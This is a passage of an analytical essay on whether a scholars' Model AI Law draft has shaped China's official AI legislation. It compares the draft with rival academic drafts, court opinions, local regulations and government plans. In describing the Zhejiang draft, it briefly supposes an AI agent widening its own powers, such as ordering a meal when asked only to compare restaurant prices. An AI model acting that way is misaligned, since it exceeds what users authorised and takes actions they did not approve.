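The clearest evidence of influence would be a government commission to write the Model AI Law, a role for its drafters in the official legislative work, or an official text that copies something distinctive from it. Nobody can yet check China's official AI law for copying, because the government had apparently not published a draft by early December 2026.

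A government commission is weaker evidence of a draft's influence than it may seem. The State Council's office for informatization commissioned the 2005 privacy draft from a team led by Zhou Hanhua, a scholar at the CASS institute where Zhou Hui now works, yet Webster and Zhou see little of it in the eventual statute. The legislature's own first draft came 15 years later, in October 2020. The Model AI Law seems to have started without a government request, from the kind of survey that CASS funds itself.

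Copying would also be hard to prove, because Zhou Hui's group borrowed so much. If an official bill required large AI developers to set up outside supervisory bodies, officials might have adapted that rule from the privacy law, as the group did. Even the negative list has a precedent in Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation, which provided for managing high-risk products through a list. A requirement that companies get a permit before starting research on a listed system would be better evidence of influence, because China's current AI rules require nothing like it.

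### The official timeline

In its 2023 plan, the State Council included an AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature's Standing Committee. Version 1.0 came out later, so the published draft can't have prompted that decision. The plan may well have encouraged scholars to write drafts.

The State Council listed the bill again in 2024. In its 2025 plan, it no longer named an AI law and committed only to advancing legislation for AI's "healthy development". Zhou Hui's group had published versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 of its draft by then, but these had evidently not sped up the government's work on the law.

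MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025) reports a speech that spring in which Zhou Guangquan, vice-chair of the committee that reviews bills for the NPC, explained the caution. He saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law and was reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach. Zhou Hui also dislikes vague risk tiers, so the two men partly agree on method but disagree on timing. But a Chinese legislator could have many reasons for not copying a European law, so the agreement is poor evidence that Zhou Guangquan took the idea from the Model AI Law.

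The general AI article in the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Its aims, such as support for research and better ethics rules, also appear in version 1.0, but they had been in government policy papers for years.

Official interest in a comprehensive law revived in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its research on AI legislation that year. The State Council and the Standing Committee both published their plans on 11 May. As Legal Daily quotes the plans, the State Council wants to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development. The Standing Committee is more cautious. It asks unnamed "relevant parties" to get on with research and drafting, and does not say when it will review a bill.

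The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, has since repeated the promise twice. In July it said it would speed up work on an "AI Law", according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

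This is closer to what Zhou Hui wants than anything in the 2025 plan, but many others were asking for it too. The 2024 collection by 杨 and colleagues already described support for faster AI legislation as the mainstream view among scholars. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* notes that in June 2025 Legal Daily ran a front-page report on several NPC delegates who had proposed an AI law. A general call for legislation isn't evidence of the group's influence, but a proposal that cited the Model AI Law or reused its wording would be.

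The government also hasn't clearly chosen one big law over the field-by-field rules Zhi Zhenfeng prefers. In its 2026 plan, the State Council also promises separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and Wang Ruomeng repeated this in November. In August the Standing Committee began reviewing a revised Road Traffic Safety Law that covers self-driving cars, as 新京报网's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026) reports. A common argument for an AI law is that liability for self-driving accidents is unsettled, so a good traffic law would weaken the case a little.

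### The Scholars' Draft and the Zhejiang draft

Officials who want an academic text to work from now have at least three. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, notes that the rival draft pays special attention to "critical AI". The category roughly covers AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that greatly affects people's lives or basic rights, and the largest foundation models. Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun's group therefore starts with the AI that matters most, while Zhou Hui's group leaves the regulator to draw up a list.

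The third draft comes from Zhejiang University, which released version 1.0 on 24 September 2026 and version 2.0 on 7 November. Version 1.0 has 99 articles, cut from 174 over about six months. The draft's theory of risk is the most unusual of the three. Sun Xiaoxia, who directs the university's institute for digital law, explained it in 红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). He thinks the danger comes less from how powerful a system is than from a mismatch between what it can do, how reliable its judgment is, and the task people give it.

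The draft grades a system's ability to act on four levels, from assisting a person to working autonomously. It also has four levels for reliability and three for the impact of the task. Sun gives the example of medical imaging, where AI can read large numbers of scans quickly but may reason badly about a difficult case, so doctors could trust it with the first job but not the second. If a system performs poorly, a hospital could move it to simpler tasks instead of scrapping it.

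This is a serious objection to a negative list. Sun says that knowing a system's fixed category isn't enough to determine whether it is fit for a particular task. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay setting out the same theory in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, also warns against building a law only around lists of risks.

Zhou Hui could reply that companies would find a list easier to follow. Under the Zhejiang draft, a company would have to rate its product on three scales and reassess it whenever the product or the task changed. Sun admits that his team still has to work out how to test reliability and how large a mismatch must be to count. Until somebody does, the scheme would leave companies with the kind of uncertainty Zhou Hui complains of in graded systems.

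The Zhejiang draft also bans some uses of AI outright, which the negative list does not. It may regulate other uses more lightly. Permits are a procedure before launch, and scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many such procedures.

Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law gives individuals few rights beyond a right to an explanation. The Scholars' Draft devotes a chapter to users' rights. Version 2.0 of the Zhejiang draft goes into more detail for AI agents, according to 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*. Users could pause a task or withdraw their permission, and an agent could not widen its own powers by reinterpreting its instructions. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, gives the example that an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants may not go on to order the meal.

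If something went wrong, the user could complain to the company that supplied the agent, even if the fault lay in someone else's model. A user who explained why particular records mattered could normally expect an answer within 15 working days. These rights would help people find out who was responsible, which is difficult when several companies run parts of one service.

The drafts are harder to compare on supervision than on rights. Wang and colleagues consider the Model AI Law more centralized than the Scholars' Draft, which is consistent with version 1.0's plan for a National AI Office. It is unclear who would enforce the Zhejiang draft, or whether it treats open-source models differently.

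The Scholars' Draft would allow developers to train on copyrighted works in most cases, according to the summary in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Version 2.0 of the Model AI Law left open whether developers would have to pay. If the eventual law permits such training, both groups could plausibly claim credit.

The drafters may also influence each other. Version 3.0 of the Model AI Law added clauses on users' rights a year after the Scholars' Draft included a chapter on them. Zhou Hui at least knew the rival group, since he, Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun all wrote for the 2024 collection. It is unclear whether anyone from his group also worked on either rival draft.

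### Similar rules in courts and cities

Some official texts contain ideas that resemble the group's. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion telling judges how to handle disputes over AI. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University says the opinion can free open-source developers from liability, because they give their work away and can't control what others build on it. Version 2.0 proposed similar relief two years earlier.

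The judges could have thought of this without the Model AI Law. The EU's AI Act already exempts some open-source developers from some duties, and the argument about control is a natural one for a court deciding who was at fault. Shen also says that companies won't be liable under the opinion unless they are at fault. Fault is already the usual basis for liability in China's Civil Code, so this isn't evidence of the group's influence either.

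The closest resemblance is in Hangzhou's draft AI regulation, which has a separate chapter on open source covering developer communities, foundations, licences and compliance certification. 每日商报's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (2026) calls it the first such chapter in the country. The draft also proposes protection from liability for open-source data and somewhat wider fair use of copyrighted works in training. Zhou Hui's proposals for version 2.0 include open-source foundations, compliance guidance, lighter liability and fair use.

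The Hangzhou chapter has more direct explanations, though. Dong Yulan, an official at the city's development and reform commission, told Liaowang that it builds on Hangzhou's strengths in open-source AI. The Zhejiang University team also worked on its national draft while doing research for this regulation and another local one. If scholars shaped the chapter, this local team is the more likely source.

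Local lawmakers have also tended to choose what to regulate differently from the group. Liaowang describes a common pattern of grading AI by the risk of its use, with an assessment beforehand for high-risk applications and lighter controls for the rest. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted that pattern in 2022, and the newer drafts develop it. Several local drafts include sandboxes, as version 1.0 does, but regulators in China and abroad were using sandboxes before 2023.

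### Contacts with officials

The Zhejiang team has described its contacts with officials more openly than Zhou Hui has. Red Star News, which interviewed Sun, reports that the team discussed its draft with the relevant ministries and visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou, as well as leading internet firms. The discussions show that officials heard the proposals, but not that any ministry agreed with them.

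Zhou Hui's group's most promising known connection to China's lawmaking is Wang Xiang, who worked at the National Information Center in late 2024. The center belongs to the NDRC, the agency that has twice promised faster AI legislation. Wang could have passed the group's ideas to colleagues there, but his job alone isn't evidence that he did, or that anyone writing the law listened.

Officials may also have consulted Zhou Hui or other members privately, since ministries often take advice from scholars without announcing it. If so, his influence could be greater than the published documents suggest, even if the final law looks little like his draft.

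### Readers abroad

The group's reach outside China is easier to document. The evidence includes the early English translation, the DigiChina forum and Akin's notices to clients. The forum may have affected the text, since version 2.0 added the allowance for open-source models that Qiheng Chen had found missing. But Chinese developers had good reasons to ask for the same thing, so the timing doesn't prove that the group was responding to Chen.

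Foreign readers have also paid attention to a draft from outside Zhou Hui's group. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the Scholars' Draft, and AGORA marked it as an editors' pick. CSET introduces it as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which could lead readers to think it came from the government. Foreign readers could easily make the same mistake about the Model AI Law and conclude that Zhou's group has more influence in Beijing than it is known to have.
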